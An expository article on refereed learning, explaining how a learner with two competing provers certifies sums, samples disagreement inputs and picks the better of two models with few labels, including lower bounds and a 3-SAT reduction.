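The learner can answer such questions exactly with the certifiable sum protocol, which gives it the sum of t(x) over all 2^d inputs. Here t can be any function that assigns a number to each input and that the learner can query. To count the members of S, the learner sets t(x) to 1 if h₀ and h₁ differ on x and to 0 otherwise. To find the weight of S under D, it multiplies each value by the probability of x under D.

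One prover acts as the claimant and the other as the challenger.

1. The claimant states the total, along with separate totals for the inputs that begin with 0 and the inputs that begin with 1.
2. The learner checks that the two halves add up to the total and rejects the claim if they don't. Otherwise it passes the numbers on to the challenger.
3. The challenger names a half whose total is false. If both are true, it names the half that begins with 0.
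4. The claimant splits the total it gave for that half according to the next bit, and steps 2 and 3 repeat.
5. After d rounds a single input remains, with the value the claimant gave for it. The learner queries t there and accepts the claim if the value is right.

The provers then swap roles and repeat the same steps for the other prover's total. The learner keeps the first total it accepts.

Take inputs of three bits, and suppose the models differ on 001, 100 and 111. A dishonest claimant says that there are four differences:

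| Round | Claimed differences | True differences | The honest challenger names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 in all: 2 under 0, 2 under 1 | 1 under 0, 2 under 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 under 0: 1 under 00, 1 under 01 | 1 under 00, 0 under 01 | 01 |
| 3 | 1 under 01: 1 at 010, 0 at 011 | 0 at 010, 0 at 011 | 010 |

The learner queries both models at 010, finds that they agree, and rejects the claim. The liar could have split its numbers differently, for instance by claiming two differences under 00 and none under 01 in the second round. It would then have had to claim either a difference at 000, where there is none, or two differences at 001. The liar has claimed one difference too many, and however it splits its numbers, the extra difference has to end up at some input.

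When the honest prover is the claimant, it claims three differences, one under 0 and two under 1. The liar can send the learner down any path, say to 1, then 11, then 110. The honest prover has claimed no difference at 110, the learner's query confirms this, and the learner accepts the total of three.

The general proof is by induction on the number of bits, and it has two parts.

An honest claimant always passes, by induction on the number of input bits. With one-bit inputs, both values it gives are true, so the learner's query confirms whichever one the challenger names. Now suppose an honest claimant always passes with d-bit inputs, and consider inputs of d + 1 bits. The challenger's first answer fixes the first bit, which leaves 2^d inputs and a true total for them. This is the d-bit case, so the claimant passes.

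A claimant with a false total always fails against an honest challenger. With one-bit inputs, if the claimant's two values don't add up to the total, the learner notices in step 2. Otherwise at least one value is false, and the challenger names it and the learner's query exposes it. Now suppose that false totals always fail with d-bit inputs. With d + 1 bits, the learner again notices if the claimed totals for the two halves don't add up. Otherwise at least one half has a false total, the challenger names that half, and the claim fails by the d-bit case.

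So the learner never accepts a wrong sum. The guarantee has no failure probability, since nobody in the protocol tosses a coin.

The learner queries t twice, once for each claimant. If it fully trusts that one prover is honest, it could stop after the first claimant, because a claimant that fails is dishonest, so the other prover's total must be right.

For 100-bit inputs, the two runs take 200 rounds. In each round, the claimant sends the learner three numbers, and the learner relays them to the challenger. If the learner is counting differences, each number takes at most 101 bits, so the total communication for a sum over 2^100 inputs is about 15 kilobytes. In general, communication and the learner's running time are polynomial in d and grow in proportion to the number of bits needed to write down a value of t. But an honest prover with no special knowledge of the models has to evaluate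 t on every input.

The search resembles refereed delegation and AI debate, but it requires only query access to the function t, not code or a list of steps for computing it.

### What the second prover replaces

Without a challenger, the learner would have to choose the halves itself. Suppose a liar gives a false value for one input and true values for all the others. In each round exactly one half has a false total, and a learner that chooses by tossing a coin picks that half with probability 1/2. It would pick the false half in every round, and so reach the false value, with probability 2^−100.

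Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan found a way around this in 1989 with the sum-check protocol, which needs only one prover. The protocol still checks a sum over all strings of d bits, but the function being summed must be a polynomial of low degree over a finite field, such as the numbers from 0 to p − 1 with arithmetic modulo a prime p. Because the degree is low, a prover who lies about a polynomial's value at one point must also lie about its value at many others.

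MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) go through the protocol step by step. The prover sends a polynomial g₁(X) instead of two numbers. This polynomial is the sum of the function over all bits except the first, which is left as the variable X. The values g₁(0) and g₁(1) are the totals of the two halves, and the learner checks that they add up to the claimed total. The learner then sets the first variable to a random number r₁ from the field, usually neither 0 nor 1, instead of choosing a half. The prover must justify the value g₁(r₁) in the same way, with the second variable left open. After d rounds, the learner queries the function once, at the point (r₁, …, r_d).

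Take the function x₁ + x₂ modulo 7, which MIT also uses as an example. Its values on the four pairs of bits are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so the sum is 4. Suppose a liar claims it is 5. The true g₁ is 2X + 1, but the liar has to send a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5, such as X + 2. These two lines meet only at X = 1. If the learner draws any of the other six numbers, the liar must defend another false value in the next round.

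More generally, two different polynomials of degree at most k agree on at most k points, so a liar's chance of passing with a false polynomial is at most k/p in each round and dk/p overall. With 100 variables, degree 1 and a 128-bit prime, this is less than one in 10^36. The bound would be useless if the degree were as large as the field, because a false polynomial could then agree with the true one almost everywhere.

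In sum-check, the learner catches lies by testing random points. This works because the polynomial has low degree, so a lie changes its value at nearly every point in the field. In certifiable sum, a lie can be caught even if it affects only one input out of 2^100, because the honest prover knows where it is. With a second prover, the learner needs neither the low degree nor random numbers.

Sum-check works well when the learner has a description of the function. Thaler (2025) argues in *Sum-check Is All You Need* that it is the key to fast systems for producing short proofs that somebody carried out a computation correctly. The learner can turn a logical formula into a polynomial by replacing each AND, OR and NOT with arithmetic. Aaronson and Wigderson point out in *Algebrization* that the learner uses its description of this polynomial only in the last step, when it evaluates the polynomial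 at a random point.

The learner cannot take that last step with a black-box model, because the model accepts only strings of bits, and no protein's encoding has 5 as its first bit. Every function on bits has a low-degree extension, but a learner without the full table of values generally cannot compute it at other points. If the learner could query the multilinear extension, which has degree 1 in each variable, it would hardly need a prover. As Aaronson and Wigderson describe, a single query would give the whole sum, because the extension's value at (½, …, ½) is the average over all bit strings. In the three-bit example above, that value is 3/8, and multiplying it by 8 gives 3, the number of differences.

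Fortnow encountered this obstacle before he helped invent sum-check. In 1986 he and Sipser constructed a black box for which some claims of the form "no input has this property" have no single-prover proof, and they conjectured that the same was true of some claims about ordinary formulas. Sum-check disproved the conjecture three years later, but the black-box result still holds. In *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory*, Fortnow argues that the results differ because ordinary computations have algebraic structure that arbitrary black boxes lack.

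Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992) proved in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* that no single-prover protocol can do without that structure. They considered sets built by tossing a coin for each input to decide whether it belongs, and asked whether the number of members of a given length is odd or even. For almost all such sets, no single prover can reliably convince an efficient verifier of the answer.

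The argument changes whether one input belongs to the set. Suppose the set contains an odd number of 100-bit inputs, and an honest prover convinces the learner of this while the learner makes a million queries. There are 2^100 possible inputs, so at least one has a probability below 10^−24 of being queried. Adding that input to the set, or removing it if it was already there, makes the number even. A lying prover can then send what the honest prover would have sent about the old set, and the learner will almost certainly accept that the number is odd, because it is very unlikely to query the input that changed.

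Chang and colleagues extended the result to several cooperating provers. For ordinary problems, cooperating provers can prove at least as much as competing ones, but here they can't answer a question that two competing provers can answer using certifiable sum. When the provers compete, the honest one knows which input changed and leads the learner to it in 100 rounds, whereas cooperating provers have no reason to point it out.

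### Certifiable sample

The learner can use certified sums to draw its random members of S. In the three-bit example, it first certifies that S has three members, then picks a random number from 1 to 3. Suppose it picks 2. The right answer is 100, the second member in alphabetical order, but a liar answers 111. The learner sets t(x) to 1 if x belongs to S and comes before 111, and to 0 otherwise, then certifies that the sum of t is 2. This makes 111 the third member, so the learner rejects it.

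All parties must know the order of the inputs before the learner draws its number. Otherwise, a dishonest prover could rearrange them after the draw to put any member of S in second place.

The certifiable sample protocol extends this to inputs with unequal probabilities. The inputs lie in order along a line from 0 to 1, each covering a stretch as long as its probability. The learner draws a random point on the line as a threshold, and the provers name the input whose stretch contains it. An input x is the right answer if the inputs before it have a total probability below the threshold and adding the probability of x brings the total to or past the threshold. The learner can query the probability of x and use certifiable sum to get the total for the inputs before it.

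If the provers name the same input, it must be right, since one of them is honest. If they name different inputs, the learner can check both. The more likely an input is, the longer its stretch, so each input is drawn with the correct probability, and a dishonest prover can't influence which one is drawn.

To sample from S alone, the learner needs the distribution D restricted to S. This distribution gives each member of S its probability under D divided by the total weight of S, and gives every other input probability zero. The learner certifies the weight of S once, and can then compute any input's probability under the restricted distribution by querying the two models and the probability mass function of D.

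### Rounding

A probability such as 1/3 has infinitely many binary digits, so the parties cannot send it exactly. The learner therefore keeps only the first λ binary digits of each probability, which rounds it down to a multiple of 2^−λ. The rounded probabilities add up to T, which is usually a little less than 1. The learner certifies T and draws its threshold at random from the multiples of 2^−λ that are greater than 0 and at most T. This is equivalent to dividing each rounded probability by T so that they add up to 1 again.

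The resulting distribution differs slightly from the intended one. The standard measure of the difference is the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of inputs. Rounding lowers the probability of each of the 2^d inputs by less than 2^−λ, so it removes at most 2^(d−λ) in total. Dividing by T adds the same amount back, though perhaps to other inputs. No set's probability can change by more than this amount, so the distance is at most 2^(d−λ). Canetti and colleagues prove a bound twice as large, 2^(d+1−λ), but the difference doesn't matter in practice because keeping one more binary digit when rounding halves the bound.

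With 100-bit inputs and λ = 120, the distance is at most 2^−20, or about one in a million. If a model is wrong on 47% of the weight in S, its chance of being wrong on a sampled input is within 0.0001 percentage points of 47%.

The learner must divide the probabilities by the weight of S before rounding them. If S has weight 2^−60 and the learner rounded first, an error of 2^−20 could reduce that weight to zero. Dividing first requires the exact weight of S, so the probabilities in D must have a limited number of binary digits. For distributions without this property, Canetti and colleagues accept a tiny additive error in the final guarantee.

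Once the learner knows the weight of S, drawing m samples takes at most 2m + 1 certified sums: one for T, and one for each prover's answer to each threshold. For 100 samples of 100-bit inputs with λ = 120, that is at most 201 sums and less than 4 megabytes of messages. Communication and the learner's running time grow in proportion to m times log(1/δ) times a polynomial in d, where δ is the permitted distance from the true distribution. Making δ a thousand times smaller requires only ten more binary digits.

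The learner does about the same amount of work whatever the size of S, whether the models differ on half of all inputs or on a single one. It has not yet queried the ground truth, so it has its random sample of S before anyone runs an experiment.

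## Choosing the better of two nearly perfect models

Once the learner can draw random members of the disagreement set S, it only needs their true labels to compare the two models. Canetti and colleagues use this in a protocol for the zero-one loss with a multiplicative error of 1+ε and no additive error. It works as follows:

1. The learner finds the weight of S under D with certifiable sum. If the weight is zero, it picks a model by tossing a coin.
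2. It sets δ = ε/(4(2+ε)) and m = ln(1/β)/δ².
3. It draws m inputs from D restricted to S with certifiable sample, allowing a total variation distance of δ from the exact distribution.
4. It obtains the true labels of these inputs and picks the model that made fewer mistakes on them.

The coin toss does no harm, because two models that agree on every input D can produce have the same loss.

Suppose two yes-or-no models have losses of one and two in a million and never make a mistake on the same input. S then has a weight of three in a million, and the worse model is wrong on two thirds of it. With ε = 0.9 and β = 0.05, the learner needs about 500 labels, on which it can expect about 167 mistakes from the better model and 333 from the worse one. Working alone, it would need around ten million experiments.

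### Why the learner can ignore agreement

Let w be the weight of S, and let e₀ and e₁ be the error rates of h₀ and h₁ on inputs drawn from S. If c is the total weight of the mistakes the models share outside S, the two losses are

L₀ = w·e₀ + c and L₁ = w·e₁ + c.

The model with the lower error rate on S therefore has the lower loss overall. If h₁ breaks the guarantee, so that L₁ > (1+ε)L₀, then w(e₁ − e₀) = L₁ − L₀ > ε·L₀ ≥ ε·w·e₀, and dividing by w gives e₁ > (1+ε)e₀.

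When two models share mistakes, comparing them on S is easier than it looks from their losses. For example, losses of 0.101 and 0.102 differ by only 1%, but if 0.1 of each comes from mistakes outside S, one model makes twice as many mistakes as the other within S, and about 500 labels are again enough.

With yes-or-no answers, e₀ and e₁ add up to 1, so e₀ < 1/(2+ε), which equals 1/2 − 2δ. The protocol divides this margin of 2δ equally between two sources of error, inexact sampling and chance. Inexact sampling can raise h₀'s error rate by at most δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, the rate in a sample of m inputs differs from its expected value by δ or more with probability at most 2·exp(−2mδ²) = 2β², which is less than β whenever β is below 1/2. If the difference is smaller than δ, h₀ makes fewer than half of the mistakes, and the learner picks it.

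The argument works only if both models incur the same loss whenever they give the same answer. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) studies a case where they don't. In selective prediction, a model answers first on the inputs it is most confident about, so confident mistakes are penalized more than less confident ones. Two models might both answer 0 on two inputs but rank their confidence in opposite orders. If only one of those answers is wrong, the model that was less confident about it wins, so the choice can depend on labels for inputs where the models agree. In 108 comparisons on nine data sets, labels for the inputs on which the models disagreed were always enough to identify the more accurate model, but never enough to identify the better one by the selective measure. That took labels for 56–57% of the inputs on average.

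### More than two possible answers

Canetti and colleagues state their theorem for any set of answers, but one step in the printed proof holds only when there are two possible answers. That step assumes h₀ and h₁ are never both wrong on the same input in S. But if the models predict which of three sites on a protein a drug binds to, one can answer "site 1" and the other "site 2" when the truth is site 3, so both are wrong.

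This makes the intermediate claim in the proof false. Suppose that within S, h₀ alone is wrong on 10% of the weight, h₁ alone on 40%, and both on the remaining 50%. The error rates on S are then 0.6 for h₀ and 0.9 for h₁. If neither model makes mistakes outside S, h₁ has 1.5 times the loss of h₀. For ε = 0.4, the claim implies that h₀'s error rate on S is below 0.42, but it is 0.6.

The protocol itself still works, because the learner compares the two models' mistakes with each other and doesn't need either rate to be below one half. What it needs is a large enough gap between e₀ and e₁. Two facts still hold: e₁ > (1+ε)e₀, as before, and e₀ + e₁ ≥ 1, because two different answers cannot both be right. There are two cases:

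- If e₀ is at least 1/(2+ε), then e₁ − e₀ > ε·e₀ ≥ ε/(2+ε).
- If e₀ is below 1/(2+ε), then e₁ − e₀ ≥ 1 − 2e₀ > ε/(2+ε).

Either way, the gap is greater than ε/(2+ε) = 4δ. Inexact sampling shifts each error rate by at most δ. With probability at least 1 − 2β², chance raises h₀'s rate by less than δ and lowers h₁'s by less than δ. The shifts then total less than 4δ, so they cannot reverse the order. The theorem is therefore correct for any number of answers, with the same δ and m.

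### Who runs the experiments

The number of labels depends only on ε and β, not on the length of the inputs or the size of S. For β = 0.05, the formula gives the figures in the third column:

| ε | Chosen model's loss is at most | Labels in the protocol | Labels with nearly exact sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times the better loss | about 430 | about 54 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | about 1,200 | about 150 |
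| 0.1 | 1.1 times | about 21,000 | about 2,600 |
| 0.01 | 1.01 times | about 1.9 million | about 240,000 |

The last column shows that the protocol uses about eight times as many labels as it needs. Inexact sampling takes up half of the protocol's margin, which quadruples the number of labels. But more exact samples require only a few extra binary digits per message, so the learner could set the sampling distance to one in a million and keep almost the whole margin. The formula for m also gives a value twice as large as necessary, since it brings the failure probability down to 0.5% or less when the target is 5%.

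Using fewer labels also reduces communication. With 100-bit inputs and ε = 0.1, certifying 21,000 samples takes up to about 700 megabytes of messages, while 2,600 nearly exact samples take about 100 megabytes.

In the basic form of the protocol, the provers never query the ground truth. They only help the learner find the right inputs, so they could be computing companies without a laboratory. The learner then runs all m experiments itself.

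If the provers can also run experiments, query delegation moves the work to them, and the learner queries the ground truth at most once. This is the single query in Canetti and colleagues' main result, but each prover still has to label the whole list. For ε = 0.1, two honest provers would run about 42,000 experiments in total to spare the learner 21,000. A laboratory that finishes ten experiments a day would need almost six years to run its share of 21,000, or about nine months with nearly exact sampling.

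The provers may need fewer experiments if S is small. The learner draws inputs with replacement, so an input can come up more than once, and a deterministic experiment never has to be repeated. If the models differ on only 50 proteins, each prover runs at most 50 experiments, however long the list is.

### When some mistakes are larger than others

The zero-one loss counts every mistake equally, but for models that predict the distance between two atoms, a large error should usually count for more than a small one. Canetti and colleagues have a second protocol for this case, which works for any loss ℓ that is a metric. This means that ℓ is zero only for equal answers, does not depend on their order, and satisfies the triangle inequality (the loss between a and c is at most the loss between a and b plus the loss between b and c).

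The absolute difference between two numbers is a metric, but the squared difference, a common choice in statistics, is not, because it violates the triangle inequality. The squared difference between 0 and 2 is 4, while the squared differences between 0 and 1 and between 1 and 2 add up to only 2.

Sampling S at random is no longer reliable when mistakes vary in size. Suppose the models differ on 1,000 equally likely inputs. On 999 of them h₁ is right and h₀ is off by 1, but on the last one h₀ is right and h₁ is off by 10,000. The loss of h₁ is about ten times that of h₀, yet a sample of 100 inputs misses the last one about 90% of the time. The learner would then pick h₁ because it makes no mistakes in the sample.

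The learner can't look for large errors directly without knowing the truth, but it can look for large disagreements. By the triangle inequality, if the two models' answers are far apart, at least one of them is far from the truth. The protocol therefore draws each input x with probability

D(x) · ℓ(h₀(x), h₁(x)) / μ,

where μ is the average distance between the two models' answers under D. In the example, this raises the probability of drawing the decisive input from 0.1% to about 91%.

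The learner gets μ from certifiable sum and tosses a coin if it is zero. Otherwise it draws m certified samples from the rescaled distribution, with the same δ and m as before, and obtains their true labels. Let ℓ₀(x) and ℓ₁(x) be the two models' errors on an input x. The learner works out each model's share of the combined error,

r₀(x) = ℓ₀(x) / (ℓ₀(x) + ℓ₁(x)) and r₁(x) = ℓ₁(x) / (ℓ₀(x) + ℓ₁(x)),

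and picks the model with the smaller average share. In the example, h₀ has a share of 1 on the 999 small disagreements and 0 on the large one, so its average share is about 9%, and the learner correctly prefers it.

For the zero-one loss, this is the same as counting mistakes on S. All disagreements have the same size, so the rescaled distribution is D restricted to S. If both models are wrong, each gets a share of one half, which does not affect the comparison.

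Atomic distances can have infinitely many digits, so the parties have to round them. For d-bit inputs, distances of at most M and a multiplicative factor of α, Canetti and colleagues' protocol keeps 6d + log₂(αM/η) binary digits, so rounding adds at most η to the guarantee. With 100-bit inputs, M = 100, α = 4 and η equal to one in a trillion, this is about 650 digits. Making η a million times smaller requires about 20 more digits but no more experiments.

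### Where the factor 3 comes from

For general metrics, Canetti and colleagues prove the weaker guarantee that the chosen model's loss is at most 3+ε times the better model's. The proof assumes that h₁ breaks this guarantee, so L₁ > (3+ε)L₀, and uses the triangle inequality twice to show that h₀'s average share R₀ is less than one half.

The distance between the models' answers is at most ℓ₀(x) + ℓ₁(x). This sum is the denominator of r₀(x), so multiplying r₀(x) by the distance gives at most ℓ₀(x). Averaging over D and dividing by μ gives R₀ ≤ L₀/μ.

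Second, the distance between the answers is at least ℓ₁(x) − ℓ₀(x), so μ is at least L₁ − L₀. This is more than (2+ε)L₀, and therefore R₀ < 1/(2+ε). The two shares add up to 1, so h₁'s average share is more than one half. The margin is 2δ, as with yes-or-no answers, so the same m is enough. About 430 labels guarantee a factor of 4, and about 21,000 guarantee a factor of 3.1.

The proof needs μ to be more than twice L₀. Its only lower bound on μ is L₁ − L₀, so it has to assume that L₁ is more than three times L₀.

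The protocol can indeed go wrong at smaller ratios, as a calculation that is not in the paper shows. Let the truth be 0 everywhere, let all inputs be equally likely, and measure errors by the absolute difference. Model h₀ always answers 1. Model h₁ answers 0 on a quarter of the inputs and 2 on the rest:

| Inputs | Error of h₀ | Error of h₁ | Distance between answers | Share of h₀ | Share of h₁ |
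|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Three quarters | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Average | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The loss of h₁ is 50% higher, but the average shares are equal, so the learner's choice depends on chance no matter how many labels it collects. If h₁ answers 0 on 30% of the inputs instead of 25%, its loss is still 1.4, but its average share falls to about 47%, so more labels make the learner more likely to pick the worse model.

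### Removing the factor 3

These examples show a weakness of one protocol, but they don't rule out a better one. Canetti and colleagues' lower bounds concern the learner's access to information and the provers' running time, and none shows that a factor of 3 is necessary.

Older work in statistics suggests a way to avoid it. *Active Comparison of Prediction Models*, by Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer, considers a learner that has no provers but can read its whole pool of unlabelled inputs, and that wants to find the better of two models with as few labels as possible. In the simplest versions of the method, the learner samples evenly from the inputs on which two classifiers disagree. For models that predict numbers, it samples inputs in proportion to the distance between the two predictions. On spam filtering and two regression tasks, the method needed 70–90% fewer labels than ordinary random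 testing to reach the same accuracy.

Canetti and colleagues' protocol samples in much the same way, but the two methods treat the labelled inputs differently. Sawade and colleagues correct for the uneven sampling by multiplying each error by the input's original probability and dividing by the probability with which they drew it. For Canetti and colleagues' rescaled distribution, this weight is μ divided by the distance between the models' answers. Since μ is the same for every input, the learner can leave it out and average

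v(x) = (ℓ₁(x) − ℓ₀(x)) / ℓ(h₀(x), h₁(x)).

It then picks h₀ if the average is positive and h₁ if it is negative. The only change to the protocol is the denominator, which is now the distance between the two answers instead of the sum of their errors.

With this change, the protocol achieves a factor of 1+ε for every metric. Neither paper states this result, but the proof is short. By the triangle inequality, v(x) lies between −1 and 1, so no single input can dominate the average. The expected value of v under the rescaled distribution is (L₁ − L₀)/μ, because the distance between the answers cancels. This value is positive whenever h₁ is the worse model. The triangle inequality also gives μ ≤ L₀ + L₁, so if L₁ > (1+ε)L₀, the expected value is greater than ε/(2+ε) = 4δ.

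Inexact sampling can lower the expected value of v by at most 2δ, because v ranges over an interval of length 2. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average falls 2δ or more below its expectation with probability at most exp(−2mδ²) = β². The δ and m of the original protocol are therefore enough.

In the example with losses of 1 and 1.5, v is −1 on a quarter of the inputs and 1 on the rest, so its expected value is 1/2. About 24 labels are enough to pick h₀ with at least 95% probability.

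## What the learner and the provers cannot do without

In the protocol for nearly perfect models, the learner must be able to query the ground truth f and the probability mass function at inputs it chooses, and an honest prover may have to run both models on all 2^d inputs. Canetti and colleagues construct hard cases to prove that no protocol can avoid these requirements in general.

### Labelled samples are not enough

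Suppose the learner cannot order experiments and only gets labelled samples.

In the hard case for such a learner, model h₀ outputs 0 on every input. Model h₁ differs only on the all-zeros input, where it outputs 1. The distribution D gives this input a weight of 2η and spreads the rest evenly over all other inputs. A coin toss decides which model is the ground truth f. All parties fully know D and both models, and the provers can also query f freely.

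Prover 0 now behaves exactly as an honest prover would if h₀ were the truth, and prover 1 does the same for h₁. The coin flip determines which of them is actually honest, but the learner has the same two conversations either way. The models agree on every input except the special one, so the learner can only guess until that input appears in its labelled samples.

To be right with probability 2/3, the learner needs at least a one-in-three chance of drawing the special input, which takes about 0.2/η samples, or about 200,000 if η is one millionth. A learner with query access needs only one query, for the value of f at the special input. Allowing a multiplicative error as well makes no difference, because the better model has a loss of zero.

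Canetti and colleagues give the decisive input a weight of exactly η in their printed proofs. The wrong model's loss is then η, which the guarantee still permits, so the weight has to be slightly larger. Doubling the weight changes only the constant.

A second prover helps a learner in this position very little. Goldwasser and colleagues' protocol already uses only about 1/η labels with a single prover, so adding another can reduce that number by at most a constant factor.

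### The learner must know how likely each input is

A learner that can query f but can only sample from D faces the same limit. Suppose everyone knows that the true answer is 0 on every input. Model h₀ is wrong only on the all-zeros input, and h₁ is wrong only on the all-ones input. Which model is better depends on which of these two inputs D can produce.

A coin toss picks one of two distributions. One gives a weight of 2η to the all-zeros input and none to the all-ones input, and the other does the reverse. Both spread the remaining weight evenly over the other inputs. One prover follows the protocol as if the first distribution had been picked, and its opponent follows it as if the second had. The learner can query f and both models at any input, but this doesn't help because it already knows the answers. Its random inputs look the same in both cases until one of the two special inputs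 appears, which again takes on the order of 1/η draws. A single query to the probability mass function at the all-zeros input would tell the learner which distribution was picked.

A protocol with no additive error would satisfy the guarantee for every positive η, however small, so no fixed number of samples is enough for a purely multiplicative guarantee, whether the learner lacks query access to f or to the probability mass function.

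In the protein example, the researcher has the access she needs because she chooses D herself. She might want to compare two models on all of the roughly 10^26 variants of a 100-amino-acid protein that differ from the original at exactly ten positions. If she weights them equally, she can compute the probability of any protein by counting how many positions have changed. The same is true of synthetic inputs generated by a random procedure with known probabilities. For instance, anyone who can read the probabilities a language model assigns to each successive token of a text can multiply them to get the probability that the model writes that text.

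A company that runs a chatbot has a log of past user requests, but no formula for the probability that the next request will be a particular text. It could treat the log as the distribution and give each of a million entries a weight of one millionth, but the guarantee would then cover only the log. A log of a million requests cannot support an additive error much below one in a million for future traffic. With a list this short, the learner could also run both models on every entry and find all the disagreements itself.

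The company could instead fit a formula to its traffic. If the fitted distribution is within total variation distance τ of the real one, each model's zero-one loss changes by at most τ. A model chosen with a multiplicative error of 1+ε on the fitted distribution then has a real loss of at most 1+ε times the better model's, plus (2+ε)τ. With ε = 0.1 and τ = 0.01, the extra term is 0.021, which is far more than the loss of a nearly perfect model. The purely multiplicative guarantee is therefore mostly useful for inputs that somebody has designed.

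### Provers may have to search everything

Even if everyone can query everything, the provers may have to do an enormous amount of work. Suppose two inputs z and z′ are chosen at random and kept secret. Model h₀ outputs 1 at z and 0 everywhere else, and h₁ does the same at z′. All inputs are equally likely, and a coin toss again decides which model is the ground truth. The correct model has zero loss, while the other is wrong at both z and z′ and has loss 2/2^d, so a learner with a purely multiplicative guarantee cannot choose it.

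The task is hard even if both provers are honest and share everything they find with the learner. Until one of the three queries a function at z or z′, every answer is 0, and they know nothing about the coin. To be right with probability 2/3, they have to query about 18% of all inputs, which is about 200 billion if d is 40 and about 2 × 10^29 if d is 100.

This argument assumes that the provers start out knowing nothing about the models. The task becomes easy if each prover built one of the models and knows the input on which that model outputs 1. The honest prover names that input, and the learner confirms it by querying the prover's model there. One query to f at the same input then shows which model is right.

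### Reading the code does not help in general

Canetti and colleagues prove that provers can't, in general, avoid the search by studying the models' code. They show how to turn any fast protocol with a purely multiplicative guarantee into a fast method for 3-SAT, a famously hard problem.

A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses joined by AND, and each clause joins up to three variables or negated variables by OR. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any assignment of 0s and 1s to the variables makes the formula true. Setting x₁ to 0 and x₂ to 1 makes (x₁ OR x₂) AND (NOT x₁ OR x₃) true, but no assignment makes (x₁) AND (NOT x₁) true. Checking one assignment is easy, but d variables have 2^d assignments. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so an efficient algorithm for it would give an efficient algorithm for every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

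Suppose somebody has a refereed learning protocol that picks a good enough model with probability at least 2/3, with no additive error. The following procedure uses it to decide whether a formula φ has a solution:

1. Build two models from φ. Model φ₀ is φ AND x₁, and model φ₁ is φ AND (NOT x₁).
2. Toss a coin to choose one of the two models as the ground truth f.
3. Run the protocol, playing the learner and two honest provers. Give all three the text of both formulas, and answer their queries to f by evaluating the chosen formula. Note whether the learner picks the model that the coin chose.
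4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. Declare that φ has a solution if the learner picked the coin's model in at least 7/12 of the runs.

If φ has a solution, that solution sets x₁ to either 1 or 0, so it makes exactly one of the two models true, and the models differ on that input. The model that the coin selects as the ground truth has zero loss and the other does not, so the learner must pick the coin's model with probability at least 2/3. In the example with three variables, φ₀ is true for 101 and 111 and φ₁ is true for 010 and 011, so the wrong model errs on four of the eight inputs.

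If φ has no solution, both models and f output 0 on every input. Nothing the learner or the provers see depends on the coin, so the learner picks the coin's model with probability exactly 1/2. The threshold of 7/12 is halfway between 1/2 and 2/3, and by Hoeffding's inequality, 216 runs are enough to keep the chance of a wrong verdict below 5%.

If φ has m clauses, the procedure takes at most about m times as long as the protocol, because answering a query to f means evaluating up to m + 1 clauses. A protocol in which the learner and the provers all run in polynomial time would therefore give a polynomial-time randomised algorithm for 3-SAT. As with the hidden inputs z and z′, both provers are honest throughout, so the difficulty comes from detecting whether two programs differ at all, not from distrust.

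Allowing an additive error η removes this difficulty. If a formula with 100 variables has a single solution, the two models differ on inputs of total weight 2^−100, so the learner may choose either model when η is larger than that.

### How hard 3-SAT is

When Canetti and colleagues revised their paper in March 2026, they could refer to a common assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time. Under the precise version, the exponential time hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for formulas with n variables, where c is a fixed positive number.

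In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs that the hypothesis is false. OpenAI's algorithm takes about 2^(c·n·log log n/√log n) steps, times a polynomial, for some constant c, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog, Computational Complexity. The fraction log log n/√log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below any fixed share of n. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a simpler refutation.

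The reduction from 3-SAT therefore no longer implies that provers need exponential time, but it still rules out polynomial-time protocols unless 3-SAT has an efficient randomised algorithm. Whether such an algorithm exists is closely tied to whether P equals NP. Nobody had publicly settled whether P equals NP by the end of November, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) described speculation about unpublished breakthroughs.

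The new algorithm even helps honest provers in theory, because it also counts a formula's solutions. The number of inputs on which φ₀ and φ₁ differ is the number of solutions of φ₀ plus the number of solutions of φ₁, minus twice the number of solutions of φ₀ AND φ₁. The algorithm can handle all three formulas, even when some of the input bits are fixed. If the models are 3-SAT formulas and all inputs are equally likely, an honest prover can therefore take less than exponential time to compute every total that certifiable sum requires.

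This changes nothing in practice yet. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses.

### Models that use only a few input bits

Provers can be efficient if the models are simple enough. One simple kind of model is a j-junta, a function that depends on at most j of its input bits. For example, a model that predicts a disease from 1,000 yes-or-no genetic markers but uses only ten of them is a 10-junta. *Junta Distance Approximation with Sub-Exponential Queries* (2021) lists feature selection and computational biology as areas where juntas arise naturally.

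Canetti and colleagues adapt their zero-one protocol to two j-juntas, with all inputs equally likely. Together, the models depend on at most 2j bits. The provers try every setting of these bits and record where the models differ. The other bits have no effect on either model, so the provers can work out the size of the disagreement set S and the position of each member from this record. The learner then certifies the size of S, draws random members and compares the models on them as before.

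The provers run in time 2^(2j) times a polynomial in d. For d = 1,000 and j = 10, they go through about a million settings instead of all 2^1,000 (a 302-digit number) inputs.

A learner without provers needs on the order of 2^j queries, because the models may differ only when the relevant bits form one secret pattern. But 2^10 is only 1,024, so the provers don't save the learner any work in this example. Certifying one sum over 1,000-bit inputs takes 2,000 rounds and about 1.5 megabytes of messages. The learner could shorten this by running the protocol on the 20 relevant bits and filling in the other 980 at random, but querying each model on all 1,024 of its patterns and computing S without help would be simpler.

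The provers become useful for larger j. If 2^j equals d^c, a learner working alone needs on the order of d^c queries, and c can be larger than the exponent in the running time of a learner with provers. The provers' running time stays polynomial in d if c is fixed. When d = 1,000 and c = 3, j is about 30. When j is 60, there are 2^60 settings, which is too many for almost any prover.

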